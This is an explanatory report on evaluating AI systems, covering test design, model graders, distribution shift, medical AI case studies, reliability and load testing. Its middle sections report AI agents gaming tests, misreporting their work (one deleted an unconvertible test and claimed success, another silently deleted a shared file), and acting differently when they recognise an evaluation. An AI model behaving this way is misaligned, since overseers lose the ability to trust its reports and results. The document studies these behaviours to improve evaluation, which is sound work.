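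The test cases should come from the job. Singapore AISI suggests that tests of software that writes up medical appointments use summaries of conversations between doctors and patients instead of multiple-choice questions. The council has years of enquiries it could use. It should list the kinds of enquiry it gets and choose some of each, because a random sample may contain too few of an important kind. If 2% of enquiries come from people facing eviction, a random sample of 500 would include only about 10.

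Suppose the council instead tests 100 enquiries about eviction and 400 others, and the chatbot fails on 20 of each. The failure rate in the test is 40 out of 500, or 8%. But only 2% of real enquiries are about eviction, so the failure rate across all residents' enquiries would be 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 5%, or 5.3%, though it would still be 20% for people facing eviction.

There is no universal pass mark for such a test. Singapore AISI suggests that organisations list the failures they would never accept, and fix and retest the system whenever one appears. For other failures, they can compare the system with its previous version, with similar systems or with people doing the same work. Even if a test finds no unacceptable failures, the system may still produce them. If the chatbot gave dangerous advice in 1% of cases, it would give about ten dangerous answers in a week of 1,000 enquiries, but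 a test of 300 cases would still miss the problem about one time in 20.

### Counting errors in open-ended output

A fraud model either flags a case or doesn't, so its errors are easy to sort. A chatbot can be wrong in many ways, but an evaluator can still separate the enquiries it should have answered from the rest. Suppose advisers find that the council's documents answer 400 of 500 test enquiries, and that the chatbot should pass the other 100 to staff.

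| | Should answer | Should pass to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct answer | 340 | 0 |
| Gave a wrong or invented answer | 24 | 15 |
| Passed to staff | 36 | 85 |
| Total | 400 | 100 |

The chatbot refused 36 of the 400 enquiries it could have answered, or 9%. It invented an answer to 15 of the 100 it should have passed on. Altogether it gave 379 answers, of which 39, or about 10%, were wrong. If the council had tested only enquiries that its documents could answer, it would have put the share of wrong answers at about 7% and missed the 15 invented answers.

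Naming the chatbot's errors as invented answers and needless refusals is clearer than calling them false positives and false negatives, because those terms depend on what counts as a positive. If giving an answer counts as a positive, an invented answer is a false positive and a needless refusal is a false negative. For a filter that blocks dangerous requests, blocking counts as a positive, so a needless refusal is a false positive. As with a fraud threshold, the council can trade one error for the other, here by telling the chatbot to pass on more of the cases it is unsure about. A needless refusal may mean a resident has to make a phone call, whereas an invented deadline may cost them a month's benefit, so the council might accept quite a few needless refusals to prevent one invented answer.

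Agents can also take wrong actions. An agent that handles refunds might pay the wrong amount, exceed its authority, or report a refund that it never made, so the evaluator has to check the payment records as well as the agent's message to the customer. Singapore AISI adds that if the agent has to follow a fixed procedure, the evaluator should check each step in order. If the agent can choose its own route, it is fairer to check whether it reached the right result, since an unexpected route may be fine. Recording how much of a task the agent finished can also be useful, because an agent that fails at the last step may need a much smaller repair than one that fails at the first.

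### Grading with another model

Singapore AISI considers humans the most reliable graders of a system's answers but notes that they can't easily grade large numbers of them. Simple software can check facts such as whether a reply includes the right phone number, but it can't tell whether an explanation is misleading. Many evaluators therefore have a second language model grade the answers. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used a language model for at least part of their scoring.

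A model grader may give the same answer different marks on different runs. It may also share the biases of the model it is grading, and so tend to pass that model's mistakes. The council can have experienced advisers grade some of the same answers, then use their marks to measure and correct for these errors.

Suppose the advisers grade 250 answers from an early version of the chatbot and judge 150 good and 100 bad. The model grader passes 144 of the good ones, or 96%, and 36 of the bad ones, or 36%. Later, the grader marks 2,000 answers from the final version and passes 84%. That figure combines good answers that the grader rightly passed with bad ones that it wrongly passed. If *p* is the true share of good answers, then

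measured pass rate = *p* × 96% + (1 − *p*) × 36%

which rearranges to

*p* = (measured pass rate − 36%) ÷ (96% − 36%)

With a measured pass rate of 84%, *p* is 48 ÷ 60, or 80%, so 20% of the answers are bad rather than the measured 16%. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is.

An uncorrected grader also makes systems look more alike than they are. If a cheaper chatbot gives good answers 60% of the time, this grader will pass 72% of its answers. The real gap of 20 points between the two chatbots will look like 12, and the council may decide that the better one isn't worth the money.

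The correction relies on the 36% figure, which comes from just 100 bad answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 45%. Over that range, the corrected share of good answers runs from about 83% down to 76%. Advisers could narrow the range by grading more bad answers, whereas having the model grade another 2,000 answers would hardly help. The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on both versions of the chatbot. If the final version writes more fluently, its mistakes may be more convincing, so the advisers should grade some of its answers too.

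### Passing the test without doing the job

Even a careful grader can measure the wrong thing. Reward hacking, or cheating, means satisfying a task's checks in a way that defeats the task's purpose. For example, an agent tested on how many enquiries it closes could pass by closing them without answering them. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for a related problem, in which an agent solves a test task using information that it wasn't supposed to have and wouldn't have in real use. Unlike contamination of the training data, this happens during the test.

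Cheating can greatly inflate scores. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode tested 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and inspected the record of each run. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. Telling the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and warning them about the consequences in increasing detail, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under the strictest instructions, eight models still cheated to pass some tasks, and in four cases the instructions made cheating more common.

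Those figures partly reflect the test, since solutions to its tasks had been published online. But other evaluators have found cheating too. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), by the government institute UK AISI, reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. UK AISI thinks the details of a model's training have a large influence on how often it cheats.

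The institute counted all attempts to cheat, including those that failed, and it reviews its records by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published scores. It uses "cheating" without implying intent to deceive, and some of the models may have misunderstood the rules. Asking a model whether it had cheated was unreliable because models did not consistently acknowledge it. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

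The newest models vary widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the rate as 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

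A buyer can't assume that these rates will apply to its own tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes early results from a different benchmark, on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two models had tied on Gray Swan's test.

Cheating on a test also matters because an agent may do the same thing at work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The storage had more room, so a check on free space alone would have recorded a success.

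Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for similar behaviour in 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of them. One agent that was converting a set of software tests deleted a test it couldn't convert, then said the conversion was complete. A 2% rate is low enough that a user might stop checking, but an organisation that runs 1,000 such sessions a week would get about 20 misleading reports.

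Evaluators usually examine failures, but they also have to examine passes to find cheating. If the council reads 100 randomly chosen passes and finds that the agent cheated in 10, a measured pass rate of 80% falls to about 72%. However, Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both human inspectors and model graders can be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. For example, peralice at first assumed that the grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, because the model's account of its work looked honest. A closer look showed that the model had described figures that differed from those in its code. Efroni builds known loopholes into the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

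### When a model recognises the test

A score can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Evaluators of language models now often see signs of this in the reasoning that many models write out, which sometimes includes remarks that a task looks like an evaluation.

peralice tested this with a task on which Fable 5.2 had often cheated, by adding one line to the instructions stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The model's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative, and this comparison covers a single task, but a change that large would make a test far too reassuring if the model recognised the test without being told.

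An agent can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found this in all six models it examined, comparing how they handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. A buyer relying on those tests might have rejected an agent that would have behaved acceptably.

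They then told the agents different things about the test. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating its purpose changed the results substantially. Results improved when the stated purpose was correct and worsened when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

This may explain why peralice's single line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. The line told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour, which revealed that the task was a test and strongly hinted at its purpose. If this explanation is right, an evaluator should worry less about whether a model suspects a test and more about whether it can work out what the evaluator wants to see. However, the studies used different models and tasks, so the explanation is only a guess.

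Developers don't rely on such tests alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining them with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

The council can make its test harder for the chatbot to recognise by using real enquiries, keeping the spelling mistakes and irrelevant details but removing anything that identifies the resident. It can also run the same cases twice, once unchanged and once with a line explaining what the test is for. If the chatbot invents answers to 15% of the unanswerable enquiries in the first run and 3% in the second, the council knows that such cues affect the chatbot's behaviour. It should plan for at least the higher figure, because residents'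 enquiries won't include such a line.

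## Will it hold up when conditions change?

A test on real cases shows how a system performs under the conditions in which those cases arose. A new camera, rule or hospital can change the result even if nobody changes the model. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when conditions differ from those of its tests. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also ask whether a system gets worse gradually or fails suddenly as conditions deteriorate, a question they take from aviation and car safety.

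### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to train or test a system and the cases it handles in use. The difference can be in the inputs, the base rate, or the relation between the inputs and the right answer.

A shift in the inputs changes the mix of cases, but the right answer to each case stays the same. The earlier model made far more mistakes on paper applications than on online ones, so if the share of paper applications rises from 2% to 20%, its overall error rate goes from 5.5% to 10%, although it handles each application as before. An evaluator can look for this kind of shift before launch, without knowing any right answers, by comparing last month's cases with the training cases field by field. A more thorough check is to train a second model to tell training cases from recent ones. If the second model does no better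 than guessing, the inputs probably haven't changed much. If it does well, the fields it relies on show what has changed.

The base rate can differ a lot between places that do the same work. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 2.2% of patient visits at one American health system and 7.1% at another. As with the faulty applications, a lower base rate means that a larger share of the alarms are false. To find the local rate before launch, the organisation has to establish the right answer for a random sample of its own recent cases. The share of cases the model flags is quicker to check but ambiguous, because it also changes when the inputs shift.

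When the relation between inputs and answer shifts, the same case needs a different answer. If the government cut the savings limit for a benefit from £16,000 to £10,000 in April, a claimant with £12,000 would be eligible in March and ineligible in April on an identical form. Comparing old and new forms won't reveal this. The evaluator has to check the answers to recent cases afresh and see whether the model's errors rise from month to month. Listing every change in rules and procedures since the last training case also helps. Nobody announces a change in fraudsters' methods, so that is much harder to find in time.

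### Why a good model can fail somewhere else

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that happens to match the label in its training data. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two institutions. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, but about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health did. Software could identify an image's institution almost perfectly, so a model could score well partly by recognising where the image came from.

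AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The pneumonia model got 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.82 on images from a third, in Indiana. Ranking the first set of images by institution alone got 0.86. The Indiana images may also have been harder for other reasons, but the 0.86 shows that a model could score well on the first set by identifying the institution instead of the disease.

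Underspecification is a different problem, in which many models can fit the same training data and do equally well on the same test, so the test doesn't determine which one the developer gets. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained a model for reading retinal photographs several times, changing only the random numbers that start the training. The resulting models scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, but their scores varied noticeably more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

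A buyer can't tell from one score which of these models the supplier is selling. If the supplier retrains the model, the new version may behave differently on an unfamiliar camera, even if the data, training method and headline score are the same. The buyer therefore needs to repeat its tests under changed conditions after retraining. A developer can use this variation by training several models and keeping the one that performs best under those conditions.

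### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the sepsis alarm on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, and the AUROC was only 0.63. Patient Safety Solutions, a newsletter on medical errors, adds that the model raised alerts on 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. For every 1,000 stays, the hospital therefore got about 180 alerts, which caught about 23 of the 70 sepsis cases.

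Part of the gap came from differing definitions of sepsis. NHLBI, the American government's heart and lung institute, explains that the researchers used diagnostic criteria from public health bodies, whereas Epic had defined sepsis by treatment and care. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition, based on billing codes, was "not the one that is clinically meaningful". The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on those orders can score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect one.

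The site seems to have mattered as well. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital that had read only the most favourable test would have had little idea how well the model would perform there.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that each hospital can adapt to its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems and set the threshold at each system so that the model detected 60% of the sepsis cases they studied.

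| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, with results close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But Michigan had to lower the threshold to 14 to find 60% of its cases, so it would have found fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. The model did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, which suggests that it is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those they develop in hospital.

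The last column of the table matters as much as the AUROC. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this left 70% of sepsis cases. The model found 60% of those, or about 42% of all sepsis cases. All four health systems had also tuned the model to their own patients, so the study doesn't show how it would do without tuning. Because doctors saw the alerts, they may have ordered more of the tests and antibiotics that counted towards the definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate.

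Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that last problem in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by running the second version at nine Massachusetts hospitals without showing anyone the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 under the sepsis definition used in training, 0.94 under Medicare's and 0.85 under the one American health authorities use for surveillance, so a hospital has to choose a definition before it can say how good the model is.

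They also checked whether the model merely followed the doctors, by counting only the scores it gave before a doctor acted. By the training definition, removing the scores that came after an order for antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference. Removing those that came after the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The model may rely partly on doctors' suspicions, or the remaining patients may have been sicker and more alike, which would make them harder to tell apart. Precision averaged over all thresholds rose, so the results don't settle which explanation is right.

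### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but doctors can often prevent blindness if they catch the damage early. Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photos away to be checked, which could take ten weeks. Google's AI system could give a result in ten minutes and had been more than 90% accurate in the laboratory.

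*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports what happened when nurses at 11 clinics used the system. The researchers visited regularly over eight months to watch screenings and interview the nurses, while a separate study measured the system's accuracy.

The system was trained on high-quality scans and rejected images below a set quality standard. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Accuracy measured only on the accepted images leaves out these rejections. If a system rejects 20 images in 100 and reads 90% of the rest correctly, it gives a correct result for 72 of the 100.

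The clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image. Beede (2020) reports in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team then changed the procedure so that eye specialists first reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records. This avoided some unnecessary trips without changing the model.

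Later studies suggest that the model itself worked well for Thai patients. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the regional specialists who checked the images found 84.8%. Their false alarm rates were about the same.

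Rejected images remained a problem. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined a random sample of 4,537 of the more than 600,000 people Google's partners in India had screened with the system. The system found 97.0% of severe cases in gradable images, but it rejected 20.9% of all images, while human graders rejected 13.1%. Among patients over 60, about a third of the images were ungradable. The developers had set a strict standard to protect the accuracy of the readings. It could be relaxed, but more of the results would then be doubtful.

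Screening can also change the cases a system receives later. In *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, Brant and colleagues studied Thai patients who had photographs from two rounds of screening. The system found 95.0% of sight-threatening cases in the first round and 90.1% in the second, probably because the first round had already removed the obvious cases. An evaluator who tested only on first-time attendees would overestimate how well the programme would do in later years.

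### Testing under changed conditions

An evaluator can create some of these changes before launch. The simplest way is to hold out whole sites. With four hospitals, for example, the evaluator trains the model on three, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each has been left out once. A random split would put patients from every hospital in both the training and test sets, so a model that had learned to recognise the hospitals would still score well. The worst of the four results matters most, because the buyer doesn't know which of these hospitals its own most resembles.

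Testing on records from a later period is more informative for a model that each buyer tunes on its own records. Dutta and colleagues trained such a model on patients from January to May 2023 and tested it on patients from March to August 2024. They also calculated its performance week by week, which can reveal changes that a single figure for the six months could hide, and found no decline.

The evaluator should report the worst subgroup as well as the average. In the Massachusetts study, the overall AUROC was 0.89, but that figure included many patients who went home from the emergency department, most of whom were easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Subgroup results can mislead when they rest on very few cases. By one definition, the worst result in the study was 0.04, for women admitted from obstetrics,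 but only one of those 1,397 patients had sepsis. An evaluator should decide beforehand which groups matter and how many cases each one needs.

The evaluator should next degrade the inputs in ways that are likely to happen, such as darker and blurrier photographs for a retinal system or missing blood counts for a sepsis model. The evaluator should count rejected cases as well as wrong answers, and find out who has to deal with the rejected cases. Systems from different suppliers may perform quite differently on the same images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that the share of cases found ranged from 59.7% to 97.7% across several retinal systems validated in India.

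For a chatbot or agent, the equivalent is to reword requests without changing their meaning. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of rewording "cancel my subscription" as "end my plan". They measure robustness by dividing the success rate under changed conditions by the ordinary one. If an agent completes 80% of tasks as originally worded and 60% when reworded, its score is 0.75. Evaluators have to report the ordinary success rate beside this ratio, because an agent that completes 20% of tasks under either wording would get a perfect 1.

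### Repeating the same task

Agents can also give different results when nothing has changed. Suppose an agent handles a certain refund request correctly in 90% of independent runs. If eight customers make that request, the chance that the agent handles all eight correctly is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Eight clean runs are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails one time in ten would still produce eight clean runs in a row 43% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 29.

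The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of failure. Another agent might also succeed in 90% of runs, but do so by always completing nine tasks in ten and always failing the tenth. It would then succeed in all eight runs on 90% of its tasks. This agent is much easier to use, because the organisation can find out which tasks it fails and give those to staff. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish the two with a measure of consistency. For each task, they take the share *p* of runs that succeed, calculate

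consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

and average the results over all tasks. The first agent scores 0.64 and the second scores 1. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0.

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Rabanser and colleagues then tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general tasks, such as finding information online, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded it five ways, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail with 20% probability.

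Over those two years the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and how well they could predict their own success, improved only a little. It improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the general ones. Most models still performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when only the wording of the request changed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

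These findings come from two sets of tasks, each run with one software setup, and the strongest models now on sale are newer than all 15 tested. A buyer should therefore measure its own agent's reliability rather than assume that it is as poor or that a newer model has solved the problem. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum for each measure before the runs begin and not combining the measures into one score. It also recommends recording whether the agent recovers from its errors and how long it takes to return to a safe state.

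### Changes that nobody thought to test

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that testing before deployment can catch some kinds of failure but can't fully predict how a system will behave among real people and institutions. Users adapt to the system and find uses for it that its developers never considered. The paper concludes that organisations need to keep auditing systems after launch.

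An organisation can still prepare for a change without foreseeing its cause. The retinal system rejects a blurred photograph whether the blur comes from a dirty lens, a shaky hand or a cataract. Before launch, the organisation can specify which sites, cases and inputs the system may handle and what will happen to everything else. It can also plan to adjust the system's threshold. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a study at two London screening services in which researchers monitored how many women the system would recall for further tests and adjusted its threshold to suit local conditions.

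Such limits work only if the fallback can handle the cases the system doesn't. The Thai system was right to reject images it couldn't read, but the original fallback was an appointment that some patients would struggle to attend. At Michigan, nearly a third of sepsis cases began before the alarm could produce a reliable score, so the hospital needed another way to detect them. The evaluator has to test the fallback too, with as many cases as it will probably receive, based on the stress tests.

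Limits also work only for changes that somebody can detect. If the relation between the inputs and the correct answer changes, cases can still look normal while the system may give wrong answers with high confidence. The best available precaution is to check a random sample regularly and decide in advance when to stop using the system. Suppose an office checks 200 decisions a month from a system that normally gets 5% wrong, and suspends it if it finds 17 or more errors. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the office will suspend the system in the first month about four times in five. If the error rate stays at 5%, the office will suspend it needlessly about once in 40 months.

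By the time a monthly check finds a problem, the system will have made a month of bad decisions. An office that has wrongly delayed some payments can pay them late and apologise, so it can reasonably launch with fairly wide limits on the system's use and rely on the monthly check. A hospital can't undo the harm from a month of missed sepsis, so it has more reason to start with the wards and patients on which it has tested the alarm, and to keep its existing checks for everyone else.

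## Will it still work at full volume?

A system can face more cases after deployment than it did in testing, even if the kinds of case stay the same. Evaluators often test a system on a few hundred cases while nobody else is using it. In full use, many requests share the same computers and the same staff have to review all the flagged cases, which can make the system slower, less accurate or both.

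### Throughput, latency and capacity

Throughput is the number of requests a system completes in a given time, and latency is the time from a request to its answer. Tail latency is the latency of the slowest requests, usually reported as the time within which 99% of requests finish (the 99th percentile). Capacity is the highest throughput a system can sustain while its latency and answers remain acceptable.

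The average response time doesn't show how slow the slowest replies are. In an example from NVIDIA's *AIPerf*, the guide to a testing tool, requests from 100 simultaneous users took 2.1 seconds on average but 3.6 seconds at the 99th percentile. A resident who sends a chatbot ten messages has about a one-in-ten chance of getting at least one reply that is among the slowest 1%.

Throughput and latency are connected by Little's law:

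requests in progress = arrival rate × average latency

Suppose the supplier of the council's chatbot also serves many other councils, and residents send 20 requests a second in total. If each reply takes 3 seconds, 60 requests are in progress on average. If replies slow to 6 seconds, that rises to 120, and the supplier needs enough memory for all of them.

A supplier with room for exactly 60 requests has no spare capacity. If 22 requests arrive each second and the system can finish only 20, the queue grows by two a second. After ten minutes, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one waits a minute before the system starts on it.

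Waiting times start to rise well before that point because requests arrive irregularly. When several arrive together some have to wait, and the system can't make up for this with time it spent idle earlier. The simplest model of this has one server that takes requests one at a time, with random arrivals and processing times that vary widely around an average of *S*. A new request finds *L* others in the system on average, so its total time *W* is *S* × (*L* + 1). By Little's law, *L* is the arrival rate × *W*. Combining the two gives

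*W* = *S* ÷ (1 − utilisation)

where utilisation is the arrival rate × *S*, or the share of the time that the server is busy. If *S* is 3 seconds:

| Utilisation | Average latency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 seconds |
| 80% | 15 seconds |
| 90% | 30 seconds |
| 95% | 60 seconds |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

Raising utilisation from 50% to 55% adds less than a second to the wait, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds half a minute. Language-model servers process many requests at once, so their figures differ, but their delays also grow faster near capacity. *Benchmark Suite Results*, from MLCommons, an industry group that runs standard speed tests, warns that latency "always explodes as utilization peaks".

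### Load, spike and endurance tests

A load test sends a system the traffic expected in use and, as Databricks explains, checks whether the system meets requirements such as latency and requests per second. A spike test raises the traffic suddenly to see whether the system keeps working and how quickly it recovers. An endurance test runs for days, because some faults, such as software gradually using up its memory, take that long to appear.

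The simulated traffic has to resemble real traffic. *Benchmarking Workload Profiles for Large Language Model Serving* (Mondal and Gaikwad, 2026), a draft specification, defines each type of traffic by the length of inputs and outputs, the form of the output, the sensitivity to delay, the pattern of simultaneous use, and the caching, or reuse of earlier work. If a test repeats the same 50 questions, the system may reuse most of its work and look faster than it will be with real residents.

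Input length matters most for agents, which often reread the whole history of a task at each step. In a set of coding and office tasks that NVIDIA (2026) describes, the median input grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. A test that covered only first responses would greatly underestimate the load.

A simple test program waits for each reply before sending the next request, so when the system slows down, the program sends less traffic and the overload disappears. Real residents don't wait for each other's replies, so the program should send requests at random times, whether or not earlier replies have arrived. It should also allow for peaks in other customers' traffic, since many councils send out their tax bills in the same few weeks.

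The evaluator should record throughput, average and tail latency, failed requests, cost, and how many cases the system passes to staff. Somebody also has to mark a sample of the answers, because a system can stay fast by giving worse ones. The pass levels should follow from the intended use. For the shared chatbot, they might be:

| Test | Traffic | Pass level |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 20 requests a second for two hours | 99% of replies finish within 10 seconds, fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests fail, and the share of right answers falls by less than 2 percentage points |
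| Spike | A jump from 20 to 60 requests a second for ten minutes | Residents who can't get an answer see a phone number, and latency returns to normal within five minutes |
| Endurance | 15 requests a second for three days | Latency and failures show no upward trend |

An office that scores applications overnight could accept a latency of several minutes, as long as the whole batch is ready by morning. The Universal Credit advances model has to return each score before the payment goes out, so the department needs to decide what happens when a score is late. Paying anyway lets some fraud through, while waiting delays payments to honest claimants.

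### What MLPerf Inference measures

Buyers can compare hardware using MLPerf Inference, MLCommons' main set of speed tests for trained models. The current round, v6.1, came out on 16 September 2026 with results from a record 30 organisations, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Each test fixes a model, a dataset and a minimum accuracy, and companies report how fast their systems run it. In the Closed division everyone uses the same model, so results are easier to compare. The Open division allows different or retrained models.

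MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* describes two main scenarios for large servers. In the offline scenario, all requests arrive at the start, and the result is the throughput. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random times, and the result is the highest arrival rate at which the system still meets a latency limit, normally for 99% of requests. The offline result would suit the office that scores applications overnight, and the server result would suit the chatbot.

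The latency limits can be looser than a buyer expects. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open language model that was added to the tests in April 2026, the server scenario allows 3 seconds for the first token and 80 milliseconds for each later one, according to MLCommons (2026). A 500-token answer could take about 43 seconds within those limits. A stricter interactive scenario lowers the two limits to 2 seconds and 15 milliseconds, which allows about 9.5 seconds for the same answer.

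The September round also added a test of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. According to Digital Matters, this test times the whole process, while the others time a single model. It is therefore closer to the council's chatbot.

MLPerf Inference leaves out prices, so any figure for cost per answer comes from a vendor. Companies also tune their systems for the tests, so a buyer using standard settings may get less speed. A cloud service adds queues and limits on how many requests each customer can send. The published results can also be hard to compare. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) found that in the April round Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different configurations, models and scenarios, and that each emphasised the numbers that suited it.

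MLPerf Endpoints, a newer benchmark from MLCommons, can test a cloud service through the same kind of connection that customers use. It measures performance at several levels of simultaneous use and shows results only for those levels, because a smooth line between measured points can suggest performance that the system never achieved (MLCommons, 2026).

A buyer still has to check more than the headline figure. NVIDIA reported in November that its new Vera Rubin system handled over ten times as many tokens per kilowatt as the previous generation, with both systems giving each user at least 50 tokens a second. But the 90th-percentile wait for the first token was 4.7 seconds on the new system, compared with 2.3 seconds on the old one. The new system was serving 1,024 requests at once and the old one 48, so these figures don't show that the new system is slower at equal load. The new system's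 results were provisional.

### How serving can change the answers

Some of these benchmarks' rules exist because a faster system may give worse answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, MLCommons measures speed on summaries of medical articles and accuracy on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. A company could otherwise use different setups for the two tests, so MLCommons also tests accuracy in the speed setup. It also requires the average answer to be within 10% of the reference length, because shorter answers take less time.

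Suppliers often compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer digits, which saves memory and lets the same hardware serve more requests. Many of MLPerf's older tests require a compressed model to keep at least 99% of the original's accuracy, so an image classifier that was 76.46% accurate could drop to 75.7% and still qualify. In a fraud model, small changes in the scores would matter mainly for applications near the threshold, where they could turn a pass into a flag. A buyer that will use the compressed version should test that version.

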